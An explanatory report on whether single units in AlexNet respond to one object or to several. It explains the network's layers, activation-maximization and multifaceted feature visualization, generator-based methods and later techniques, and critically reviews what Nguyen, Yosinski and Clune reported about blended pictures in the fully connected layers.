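# Do single units in image-recognition networks respond to one object or to several? Object selectivity in convolutional and fully connected layers

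## What does it mean for a unit to respond to one object or to several?

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made synthetic pictures of what single units respond to in a neural network that classifies photographs. The pictures for units in the convolutional layers often showed one centred object, while those for units in the fully connected layers more often showed several, as Yosinski and others had found a year earlier. Pictures for units in the hidden fully connected layers often looked like blends of very different things, such as a turtle and a scuba diver.

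"Several objects" can mean at least three things, and whether a unit's response to several objects is a fact about the unit or about the pictures depends partly on which is meant. It helps to know first what a unit is and how convolutional and fully connected layers differ.

### An image's path through AlexNet

The network was a close copy of AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The copy's five best guesses miss the right label for 20.1% of images, compared with 18.2% for the original. Nguyen and colleagues call the differences inconsequential, so this report refers to both networks as AlexNet.

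ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The competition's training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as tiger shark, bell pepper and grocery store, and most of the photographs show a single object near the centre. The network has to predict each photograph's label. AlexNet has roughly 60 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. For each batch of photographs, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct labels and adjusts every weight slightly to make those labels more probable. The labels specify the correct output for the last layer only. Nobody specifies what units in the earlier layers, called hidden layers, should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

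A unit is a computing element that outputs a single number, called its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero instead, a step known as rectification and written f(x) = max(0, x). With inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a constant of 0, the sum and the activation are both 3. If the last weight were −1, the sum would be −3 and the activation would be 0. A unit therefore responds strongly when large inputs coincide with its positive weights, and "what a unit responds to" means the kind of image that produces a strong response.

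The input image has 227×227 pixels with three colour values each. (The designers' slides give 224, which does not fit the arithmetic below.) Each unit in the first convolutional layer, conv1, takes its input from a square of 11×11 pixels, so it has 11×11×3 = 363 weights. The next unit applies the same 363 weights to a square four pixels further along. The square has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 possible positions in each direction, so 3,025 units apply the same weights at different places in the image. These units form a channel, and their use of the same weights is called weight sharing. Conv1 has 96 channels, each with its own weights. The layer therefore has about 290,000 units but only about 35,000 weights. Without sharing, it would need about 105 million weights.

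Max pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. It moves a 3×3 window across each channel, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest activation in each window. Pooling has no weights to learn, makes the grid coarser, and discards the pattern's exact position within the window. Later convolutional layers process the grids of activations below them as conv1 processes pixels. A conv3 unit takes a 3×3 block of positions across all 256 channels of the pooled conv2 grid, 2,304 numbers in all, and can respond to combinations of the patterns found there.

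Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017), in *CNN Architectures*, give the sequence of shapes, here without two normalization steps that leave the shapes alone:

| Layer | Operation | Output (height × width × channels) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 filters of 11×11, every 4 pixels | 55×55×96 |
| pool1 | largest of 3×3, every 2 positions | 27×27×96 |
| conv2 | 256 filters of 5×5 | 27×27×256 |
| pool2 | largest of 3×3, every 2 positions | 13×13×256 |
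| conv3 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 13×13×384 |
| conv4 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 13×13×384 |
| conv5 | 256 filters of 3×3 | 13×13×256 |
| pool5 | largest of 3×3, every 2 positions | 6×6×256 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 units |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 units |
| fc8 | fully connected, one unit per class | 1,000 units |

(A filter is the set of weights that one channel shares.)

Papers differ in what they count as a unit. The table gives conv5 13×13×256 = 43,264 units, which matches the designers' count. But Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 256 units for the same layer because they count channels. The difference usually doesn't matter, since all the units in a channel respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. It does matter when comparing the number of "units" of some type in conv5 with the number in fc6.

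Weight sharing also lets us draw a channel as a map. The 169 units of a conv5 channel all measure the same pattern, each at a different position. If we overlay their activations on the photograph as a 13×13 grid of grey levels, the bright cells lie roughly where the pattern is.

Nothing like this works for fc6. Each fc6 unit takes in all 6×6×256 = 9,216 numbers from the last pooling step and has a separate weight for each. It can give a high weight to a pattern at the top left and a negative weight to the same pattern at the bottom right, so position can influence its activation. But the unit itself has no position, and no other unit applies the same weights elsewhere. The 4,096 activations could be arranged in a 64×64 square, but which units were neighbours would depend only on their numbering. With a separate weight for every input to every unit, the three fully connected layers hold around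 58 million of the network's 60 million weights.

Layer fc7 takes its input from fc6 in the same way, and fc8 from fc7. The 1,000 activations of fc8 are class scores, which a final softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

### Three meanings of "several objects"

In the least interesting sense, a unit responds to several objects when one synthetic picture made for it contains several things. Early pictures made for the ostrich unit in fc8 contain many ostrich heads, some with no body attached. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the procedure, each step of which strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and adds fragments of new ones. The training photographs show far fewer heads, but the picture still contains only one kind of object. A picture can also contain objects of different kinds. One made for the milk can unit shows a can on a table, which leaves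 open whether a table alone would affect the unit.

Responding to several objects can also mean responding to visibly different versions of one concept, which Nguyen and colleagues call facets. The bell pepper unit in fc8 responds to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut open, single or in groups. Every last-layer unit that detects its class correctly must respond to several facets, because the images in the class vary in this way. Some facets look almost nothing alike. The grocery store unit, for example, responds to rows of apples, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park.

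In the third meaning, a unit responds strongly to unrelated kinds of object, each in its own photograph. This meaning makes the 2016 observation worth examining closely. For example, the synthetic picture for one fc6 unit combines a turtle and a scuba diver. From 50,000 photographs not used in training, Nguyen and colleagues collected the 1,000 that activated this unit most. These included turtles and divers, but also sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. A unit like this is a mixed unit; other writers call it polysemantic, and the term in the 2016 paper is "amalgam".

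The border between facets and mixtures is not firm. A row of apples looks no more like a shop front than a turtle looks like a truck, but ImageNet's makers gave the apples and the shop front the same label. A hidden unit has no label, and whether the fc6 unit seems to respond to one concept or several depends on how many photographs one inspects. The top 15 include turtles, divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest the description "something underwater", which would make these facets of one abstract concept. That description fails for the bells and trucks further down the ranking, though another may still fit, such as a rounded outline that all these things share.

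So much for the definitions. The practical trouble is that evidence for one of these meanings often gets taken as evidence for another, and a small invented case shows why it should not be. Let t be 1 if an image contains a turtle and 0 if it does not, and let d be the same for a diver. Here are three possible units:

| Activation | Turtle alone | Diver alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, t + d − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
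| t + d | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| max(t, d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Searching for the image with the highest activation gives the same picture, a turtle with a diver, for the units in the top two rows. The unit in the top row is not mixed, because it responds only to the combination and not to a turtle or a diver alone. The unit t + d responds to each separately, so it is mixed. The unit max(t, d) is just as mixed, but its picture may well show a lone turtle, because adding a diver does not increase the activation once the turtle is there.

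Neither a crowded or blended picture nor a clean picture of one object therefore proves whether a unit is mixed. Telling the rows of the table apart requires images that contain only one of the objects, and the unit's activation for each. Facets don't settle the question either, because a unit's response to red and green peppers is no reason to expect it to respond to trucks.

### One unit per object, or many units for each

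The question about single units is part of an older question about how a network or a brain could represent objects. At one extreme, each object has its own unit. Neuroscientists call this idea the grandmother cell. Jerry Lettvin introduced the name around 1969 in a course at MIT, where he told a made-up story about a surgeon who finds the brain cells that respond only to a patient's mother. The term began largely as a joke about a theory that few people held.

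*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained...* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict definition, in which a unit is local for a class if every image of that class activates it more than any image of any other class does. This standard is very demanding, but earlier work had found units that meet it in small networks trained to recall series of words, including one unit for the letter j. Gale and colleagues found none among the hidden units they tested in AlexNet's conv5, fc6 and fc7 layers.

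Units in the last layer come closer to responding to one object because they are trained to. For a photograph of a tiger shark, the target output is 1 for the tiger shark unit and 0 for the other 999. But when Nguyen and colleagues looked at the nine photographs that most activated a given class unit, usually at least one came from another class, even though the set contained 50 photographs of the correct class.

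A distributed code is the other extreme. Each object corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many objects. Suppose there are four units and each object switches on exactly two of them. There are six such pairs, so the four units can represent six objects, where a local code could represent only four. This advantage grows quickly with the number of units, and the 4,096 units in fc6 form more than eight million pairs. A pair of active units identifies one object, but each of the four units is active for three of the six objects, and those three will be unrelated unless someone assigned the pairs with care. Anyone who examines a distributed code one unit at a time should therefore expect to find mixed units.

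Distributed codes can become ambiguous when two objects are present at once. If a dog switches on units 1 and 2 and a bus switches on units 3 and 4, then a dog and a bus together switch on all four. Two other objects, one using units 1 and 3 and the other using units 2 and 4, would switch on the same four, so the active units don't identify which objects are present. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. Gale and colleagues suggest it as one reason why networks that must hold several words in memory develop local units while AlexNet, which has to name one thing per photograph, does not. They add that the networks with local units were also far smaller, so size could be the cause instead.

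AlexNet's use of dropout in training also counts against a purely local code in fc6 and fc7. For each training image, dropout switched off each unit in these two layers with a probability of one half. A class that depended on a single fc6 unit would therefore have lost it half the time. This is an argument about what training should favour, not a measurement of what the units do.

Most real cases fall between the extremes, and whether a code counts as local depends on what it is meant to represent. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bedroom consists of a bed, a side table, a lamp, walls and other objects that also appear in other scenes. A unit that responded only to lamps would be a local code for lamps and also one element of a distributed code for bedrooms. Similarly, a unit that responds to wheels will be active for school buses, convertibles and pickup trucks. It responds to several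 objects when scored against ImageNet's class labels, but to only one when scored against a list of parts.

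## How is a picture made of what a unit responds to?

The simplest method selects existing photographs rather than generating a new picture. A researcher runs every photograph in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks at the photographs with the highest values, called the unit's top images. For a convolutional channel, the researcher finds the position with the highest activation in each photograph and crops the patch of pixels that can influence the unit there.

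Top images are real photographs, so odd details in them don't come from the method. But a photograph contains many things. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a bird on a branch, where the unit could be responding to the bird or the branch.

Researchers commonly look at only the top nine images, which can leave out much of what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for dog faces and 8 for flowers. If the dataset contains nine dog faces that score above 8, the top nine will include no flowers, although the unit responds to flowers almost as strongly. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found a case like this in conv5 using a display they had built to show every activation live while a webcam films a scene. One channel, whose top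 nine images pointed to dog faces and contained no flowers, also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Another channel had nine human faces as its top images but also responded to a cat's face and to lions. The human-face channel may simply respond to several facets of "face", but the dog-face channel looks more like a mixed unit.

### Following the gradient

The alternative is to synthesize an image that activates the unit. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced this idea, activation maximization, in 2009. Write x for the image and a(x) for the unit's activation when the network processes it. The procedure starts with random noise. It then calculates, for each of the 227×227×3 = 154,587 colour values in the image, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. This list of derivatives is the gradient, ∂a/∂x. Each step moves the image a short way along it:

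x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. The calculation is the one that adjusts the weights in training, except that the weights now stay fixed and the image changes.

The small unit from the previous section has weights 0.5, −1 and 1. With inputs 2, 1 and 3, its activation is 3, and the derivative for each input is that input's weight. With η = 1, one step changes the inputs to 2.5, 0 and 4 and raises the activation to 5.25. A second step raises it to 7.5. Every further step adds another 2.25, so the activation has no maximum. In a real network, the derivatives change as the image changes, so the procedure has to recalculate them at every step.

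For AlexNet's bell pepper unit, this bare procedure produces an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured noise to a person. This is partly because an image has so many colour values. A network behaves almost linearly around any given image, so small changes to many values add up. If all the derivatives were the same size, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation would have the same effect as changing a single value by 1,546. A faint pattern spread over the whole image can therefore raise the activation more than a recognisable pepper does.

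That does not explain why the noise is so fine-grained. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Photographs contain more contrast in broad patterns than in fine ones, and the five conv1 filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For the fine filters to affect a conv2 unit, the unit probably needs larger weights for them. Those weights multiply the gradient as it passes back from the unit to the pixels, so the gradient favours fine detail. They add that something similar could happen in higher layers, where rare features would appear in the pictures more than they should. That would make it harder to tell whether a blend of two objects is real, though nobody had tested the idea at the time.

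### What each regulariser does to the picture

To get recognisable pictures, researchers restrict the search to images that resemble photographs. Formally, they look for

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x))

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and argmax means the image for which the expression in brackets is largest. R is called a regulariser. Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r, which turns an image into a slightly more natural version of itself after every step:

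x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

This form is more flexible, because r can be any operation at all, including ones that don't correspond to a penalty.

Their first operation, L2 decay, multiplies every value by a number slightly below one. In the small example, shrinking the inputs by 10% after each step stops them from growing without limit. They settle at 4.5, −9 and 9, nine times the weights, wherever they started. In a picture, decay prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. Because the network's input is the photograph minus the average ImageNet photograph, decay moves the picture towards that average rather than towards black.

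Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine noise but also softens real edges. Blurring is slow, so Yosinski and colleagues did it only every few steps. This loses little, because four blurs of width 1 have the same effect as one blur of width 2.

After decay and blur, a faint pattern still covers the whole image, because almost every pixel can contribute a little to the activation. Clipping removes this pattern by setting some pixels to zero, either those with the smallest values or those that matter least to the activation. Measuring exactly how much each pixel matters would mean running the network once for each of the 51,529 pixels, so this is estimated by multiplying each pixel's values by their derivatives and adding up the three colours. Clipping leaves the main object on a plain background, which may be partly why a picture seems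 to show a single isolated thing.

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by eye. Their favorite used a blur of width 1 every fourth step, very slight decay and no clipping, and it gave broad, soft shapes for a gorilla unit. For the same unit, a combination with strong decay and no blur gave fine detail, and one that clipped half the pixels left only scattered patches of the animal.

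Penalising total variation is a gentler way to smooth an image. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, as does the gradual slope 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, but the speckled row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5. The penalty therefore removes speckle without penalising a sharp edge more than a blurred one. In their multifaceted paper, Nguyen and colleagues followed each step up the gradient with 100 small steps towards a similar image with less variation.

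With jitter, the procedure keeps a 272×272-pixel canvas and passes a randomly chosen 227×227 window of it to the network at each step. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect when the window moves, but an eye or a wheel still activates the unit. Jitter makes the pictures crisper, but Nguyen and colleagues found that total variation alone worked just as well as total variation with jitter.

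These operations deal only with local appearance. The colours stay unnatural, and a picture for the bell pepper unit still shows scattered pieces of shiny skin instead of a pepper. Centre-biased regularisation, which spends more steps on the middle of the canvas, reduces the scatter but does not ensure that the pieces belong to the same pepper. If one corner of the image starts to become a red pepper and another a green one, both raise the activation, and nothing in the objective makes them match. Erhan and his co-workers found that most starting points lead to the same picture, so starting again from different noise rarely helps.

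### One picture for each facet

Multifaceted feature visualization starts the ascent from a blurry average of real photographs that all show the same facet, rather than from noise. Most of the algorithm is for finding those photographs. For the bell pepper unit, it works as follows.

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers through the network and record the fc7 activations for each, a list of 4,096 numbers called the code. Two photographs of green peppers on a cutting board may have few pixels in common, but their codes should be similar.
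2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the codes differ most and keeps only the positions along those.
3. Place every photograph on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to put photographs with similar codes next to each other.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means. This method places ten centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
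5. In each cluster, take the 15 photographs nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel. (Averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs worked less well.)
6. Run activation maximization from each average, with total variation and jitter as regularisers.

This produces ten pictures for one unit, which separate the peppers by colour, number and setting. Green peppers, for example, appear on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. The colours are far more natural than in earlier pictures, presumably because the average already has the right layout and colours.

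One of the ten clusters contained stuffed peppers. When Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper, it produced a picture of a whole pepper. The stuffing may have little effect on the unit's response, or whole peppers may be so much more common in training that the gradient leads to them from almost any nearby starting image. We can't tell which from the picture alone, so the absence of something from a picture is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it.

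Each picture depends on the regularisers and the starting point as well as the unit, so it is not the image that activates the unit most. Two of the pictures made for the grocery store unit looked so much like fruit that the network's top-ranked labels for them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. The starting average and the regularisers had kept the ascent near rows of produce, whereas an unrestricted search would have moved away from them towards a higher activation.

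The researcher also chooses the number of facets. K-means set to ten clusters returns ten, whether the photographs fall into three natural groups or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues call the true number of facets an open question.

A hidden unit has no class to draw photographs from, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images that activated it most among the 50,000 held-out photographs in the validation set. They clustered these images by their codes in the unit's own layer, such as fc6 codes for an fc6 unit. For a convolutional unit, they used patches the size of its receptive field instead of whole photographs. Each patch's code consists of the activations of all channels at one position, 384 numbers for conv3. The finished picture is also the size of the receptive field, so a picture for an early convolutional unit has much less room for a second object than one for an fc6 unit.

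A cutoff of 1,000 photographs is generous, because the set has only 50 per class. Even a perfect ostrich unit would have at least 950 photographs of other things among its top 1,000. Some of the real ostrich unit's clusters consisted of other animals, such as lizards. An odd cluster therefore doesn't show that the unit responds strongly to what the cluster contains, and checking this would require the activations. The authors also tried cutoffs between 25 and 150 photographs and saw no improvement in the pictures.

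### Pictures drawn by a trained generator

The regularisers described so far are hand-written rules. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, instead used a second network, a generator that takes a list of 4,096 numbers, like the fc6 code of a photograph, and outputs an image. It had been trained to produce an image that was close to the photograph the code came from, that caused similar activations in AlexNet, and that another network, trained to spot fakes, could not tell from a real photograph.

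To picture a unit, the procedure now changes the code y and leaves the pixels to the generator G. It looks for the code that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The second term, with λ = 0.005, keeps the code small. Each number in the code must also stay within the range usual for photographs. The gradient passes from the unit back to the image, then through the generator to the code. Changing a few numbers in the code might turn a whole pepper from green to red, whereas a step in pixel space changes each pixel separately. The resulting pictures look realistic. Generators trained on codes from conv3 or conv5 did much worse and filled the image with repeated fragments, possibly because each number in such a code describes only a small area.

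A generator this capable could produce realistic pictures that reveal little about the unit. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. In one network the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, in another their colour channels were swapped, and in a third they were blurred. The same generator then drew intact objects for the ordinary classes and cut-up, miscoloured or blurry ones for the altered classes. So it can draw things it never learned to draw, at least when the unit was trained on them. The test covered only output units. Nobody knows in advance what the picture for a hidden unit should show, and Nguyen and colleagues noted that the generator drew human and animal faces badly for some hidden units.

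Nguyen and colleagues found that for some classes, such as school bus and tabby cat, the generator produced pieces and textures instead of a whole object in a typical pose. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby photographs showed such a pose, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird for which the pictures came out well. When the researchers moved the typical photographs from five of the poorly pictured classes into new classes and retrained the network, the generator produced whole buses and standing cats for the new units. A messy picture can therefore reflect variety in the photographs of the unit's class. The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was, so the clearest picture is not necessarily the most accurate.

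The generator's pictures were all rather alike, and close to the top nine photographs. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) added variety by treating the search as random sampling. In the form that the 2019 survey gives, each step changes the code h as follows:

h ← h + ε₁ ∂log p(c|h)/∂h + ε₂ ∂log p(h)/∂h + noise

The ε₁ term moves the search towards images for which the chosen unit c is the most active in its layer. The ε₂ term moves it towards codes that another network has learned to recognise as likely for real photographs. The noise keeps the search from always ending in the same place. Older methods fit the same formula with pixels in place of the code. Plain gradient ascent has only the ε₁ term, and decay amounts to a crude ε₂ term in which images are more likely the closer they are to the average.

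Maximizing the first term, log p(c|h), also differs from maximizing the unit's activation. A picture that strongly activates the unit for the hartebeest, an African antelope, tends to activate the impala unit too, sometimes more strongly. Maximizing log p(c|h) favours features that activate the chosen unit more than the others. The pictures that Yosinski and colleagues made for hidden units maximize the raw activation, so they can contain things that also activate many other units in the layer.

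### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Later methods still use the gradient, but one popular approach describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave at the level typical of photographs and lets gradient ascent change only where the crests fall, which prevents fine noise from building up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) used MACO to picture several units at once by maximizing the sum of their activations.

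Instead of maximizing the activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the picture's activations to those of reference photographs. It sorts the activations that the photographs produce in each channel from lowest to highest, and changes the picture until its own sorted activations match. A picture full of repeated eyes would produce too many high values in the eye channels, so the repetition disappears. ResNet50, a deeper and more recent network than AlexNet, put 99.9% of VITAL's pictures for output units in the right class, compared with 29% of MACO's. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures for hidden units as matching the real patches much better than MACO's did. But those patches are the unit's top images, and VITAL uses such patches as its references, so if they show only dogs, the picture is unlikely to show flowers, even if the unit also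 responds to them.

Others have replaced the generator of 2016 with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draw something that activates the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt is a narrow channel, since whatever the words fail to express is lost. They steer the diffusion model by the activation itself, and they aim for a sample of images instead of a maximum. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) its activation, they draw images with a probability proportional to

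p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where β sets how much the activation counts. Applied to the invented unit with dog faces at 10 and flowers at 8, β = 0.5 would give a flower image 0.37 times the weight of an equally common dog image. Flowers would turn up regularly, where the top nine contain none. For the question of mixed units this is an attractive property, although Zhou and colleagues tested their method on the vision model DINOv3 and not on AlexNet's units.

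Researchers still use top images, often with a model instead of a person interpreting them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) collected the top 20 of 50,000 images for each unit it sampled and had a vision-language model judge whether a single visual feature explained them all. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a vision model a blank white image instead of photographs, strengthens one feature inside the model, and has a language model describe what appears to be in the image.

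The "features" in that last study are directions in a layer's activations, each combining many units, rather than single units. Much of the field now studies such directions because so many units respond to unrelated things, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The methods for picturing single units need little change to picture these features. *SALVE* (2025) uses gradient ascent with an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations, much as researchers did for single units ten years earlier.

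*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) made pictures for individual channels inside Stable Diffusion. The pictures for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The real images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears, never one species alone. The channel does seem to respond to a range of animals, but the pictures reached an activation of 14.3, about three times the top of its normal range of 3 to 5.

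## What did the pictures show from the first layer to the last?

In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues published pictures for selected units in all eight layers, with four pictures per unit, each started from different random noise. A year later Nguyen and colleagues did the same with multifaceted feature visualization, showing four of the ten facets they had pictured for each unit. In both sets, each picture is the size of the unit's receptive field, so a conv1 picture is 11 pixels across and an fc6 picture covers the whole image.

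### Edges, then parts and objects

The pictures for conv1 and conv2 show simple features such as edges and corners, and a unit's four facets look much the same. For conv1, this similarity was almost inevitable. The gradient of an active conv1 unit is its list of weights, whatever the image, as it was for the small unit with weights 0.5, −1 and 1. Gradient ascent therefore adds the same pattern at every step, and ten different starting images produce the same picture, apart from any remaining traces of the starting images.

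From conv2 onwards, rectification and pooling in the layers below make the gradient depend on the image, so a unit could have different facets. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in conv2. But they list as a contribution the finding that neurons at all levels are multifaceted, which doesn't fit their pictures for the first two layers.

Facets first become visible in conv3. They differ at first in rotation, pose and colour, then higher up in the number of objects, and finally in what the picture shows. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance, which look very different but are facets of a single concept. They think higher layers have more facets because their units keep responding when the colour, number, pose or setting of an object changes.

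The recognisable shapes in the 2015 pictures include wheels, eyes, shoulders, faces, handles and bottles. Using their live webcam display, Yosinski and colleagues also found channels in conv4 and conv5 that seemed to detect text, flowers, fruit and faces. This surprised them, partly because they had expected each layer to use a distributed code, and partly because none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is for faces or text. They added that not every channel corresponded to a natural part of an object.

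Nguyen and colleagues summarise the pictures by saying that convolutional units "often represent only a single, centered object". This is a loose description, since a wheel or an eye is only part of an object. The centring is probably due partly to the method, which starts the ascent from an average of patches that activated the unit strongly. Whatever activated the unit is likely to be near the middle of each patch. "Often" allows for exceptions, such as the conv5 channel that responds to both dog faces and flowers.

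### Blends in fc6 and fc7

In fc6 and fc7, the pictures are more likely to contain several objects, and many seem to merge largely unrelated things. The best-known case is unit 22 of fc6, which responds to turtles and scuba divers and whose pictures look like a turtle wearing goggles. Some clusters among its top images consisted of human faces or cars, but when Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent from the average of such a cluster, the resulting picture still looked much like the turtle with goggles.

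Their confidence about this unit varies across the paper. In the caption under its pictures, they say it responds to "something underwater". In the main text, they call this "perhaps" the best description. In the supplement, where they also list the bells, faces and trucks, they say it is unclear what the unit detects. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Ten clusters may be too few to separate the turtles from the divers, so that the ascent starts from a mixture. Or the unit may really combine different things, or represent something abstract, because the network uses it to recognise many classes.

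Unit 461 of fc6 behaves similarly. The ascent produces a yellow dog, apparently blended with a bathtub, from starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck.

But not every unit in these layers produces a blend. Nguyen and colleagues examined four hidden fully connected units facet by facet, two in each layer. The two in fc7 also produced much the same picture from every starting point, but each picture showed one kind of thing, an arch for one unit and a quail-like bird for the other. Yet Nguyen and colleagues describe the photographs that activate such units as ranging from animals to automobiles. Someone who saw only the pictures would conclude that each of these two units responds to a single object.

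### One class per unit in fc8

The blends largely disappear in fc8. Each unit's facets still differ greatly, but they belong to the same class. The restaurant unit's pictures show dining rooms by day and by night, and close-ups of plates of food. The movie theater unit's pictures show rows of seats in front of a stage, and the front of the building in daylight and after dark. The fishing reel unit has close-ups of reels, reels next to a fish on the grass, and people fishing at sea. The bow tie unit has bow ties on their own, on one person, on two people and on a cat.

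Some of these pictures contain several objects, even of different kinds, such as a reel and a fish. But they show scenes where one would expect to find those objects together, unlike a picture of a dog merged with a bathtub.

In the supplement, Nguyen and colleagues contrast the fc6 and fc7 units, whose pictures often converge, with the convolutional and fc8 units, whose pictures usually stay close to the starting image. The ostrich unit is one exception. One cluster of its top images consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet the ascent from that cluster's average produced recognisable ostriches. So units that produce blends, such as unit 22 with its turtle with goggles, are not the only ones whose pictures converge from unrelated starting images.

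Facets become more varied from conv3 upwards, but blends are common in fc6 and fc7 and rare in fc8, the deepest layer, so blending does not simply increase with depth. Full connection cannot be enough to produce blends, because fc8 is fully connected too. The obvious difference between fc8 and the two layers before it, which Nguyen and colleagues also point to, is that training assigns a class only to the units in fc8.

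### Who reported what

Nguyen and colleagues write that the blends were "not previously reported to our knowledge". They credit Yosinski and colleagues with earlier finding the other contrast, between single objects in convolutional layers and several objects in fully connected ones, and say their own better pictures make it easier to see.

The 2015 paper by Yosinski and colleagues reports that the pictures become more complex and more varied in higher layers, with a large increase in variation between conv5 and fc6. It does not explicitly say that the pictures show more objects. "Variation" here most likely means how much the four pictures for one unit differ from each other, since the researchers started from several random images to find out which changes a unit tolerates. This is separate from the number of objects in each picture. For example, a unit's four pictures could be very different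 but each show one object, or be identical and each show a crowd.

"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" (2015) comes closest to the claim about single objects when it notes that channels in the later convolutional layers tend to correspond to natural parts, such as wheels and faces. It contains no matching remark about several objects in fc6 or fc7. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune all co-wrote that paper, so they may have had in mind what they saw in the earlier pictures rather than anything they had written about them. The contrast as people now quote it dates from 2016.

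The increase in variation is also hard to reconcile with the later results. In 2015, the four pictures for an fc6 unit seemed to differ much more than those for a conv5 unit. In 2016, the fc6 pictures often looked alike even when the starting images had nothing in common. This may be because the two papers used different regularisers and different starting images (noise in 2015, averaged photographs in 2016), but neither addresses the discrepancy.

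Later in 2016, when they introduced their generator, Nguyen and colleagues summed up the earlier work more sharply. They wrote that units in the middle layers detect single objects like faces and chairs, while pictures for hidden fully connected units are "alien and difficult to interpret". Their 2019 survey still describes units as multifaceted but does not repeat the contrast between one object and several.

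### Hand-picked examples from one network

Both teams chose the units they displayed by hand. Yosinski and colleagues wanted pictures that were diverse and easy to interpret, and Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show how diverse the units are and how much their facets can differ. Choosing units by hand is a reasonable way to show that blended pictures exist, but it can't show how common they are.

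Neither team reported how many units had pictures of a single object, several objects or a blend. Nguyen and colleagues write that hidden fully connected units "often" look like blends, which could mean a fifth of them or four fifths. A count was possible, because Yosinski and colleagues had put nine pictures online for every convolutional channel and every fully connected unit, about 95,000 in all. Sorting the pictures for a random sample of 100 fc6 units into these three groups would have given an estimate of each share to within about ten percentage points. The sorter would have needed a rule for cases like the milk can on a table, and neither paper gives one.

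Repeating the count with the newer method would take more work. The code that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune released includes starting averages for two output classes, bell pepper and movie theater, but none for hidden units. It also omits the code for computing the averages, although they describe it as straightforward to write.

The evidence is narrower still because both sets of pictures come from the same trained network. Nguyen and colleagues used the weights that Yosinski and colleagues had released, so the 2016 pictures show the same units again and are not a replication.

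The generator added some evidence. Nguyen and colleagues first applied it to the original network and compared its pictures with the multifaceted ones, unit by unit. The two methods often showed the same preference for a unit, and blends appeared in both sets. They then applied the generator to a second AlexNet, which other researchers had trained on 2.5 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of places. Again, units in conv3 to conv5 seemed to prefer single objects, such as a water tower or a fountain, while units in fc6 and fc7 seemed to blend different ones.

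So the blends occur with more than one set of weights, and not only in networks trained on photographs of single centred objects. But both networks have the same architecture, and these were again selected examples without a count.

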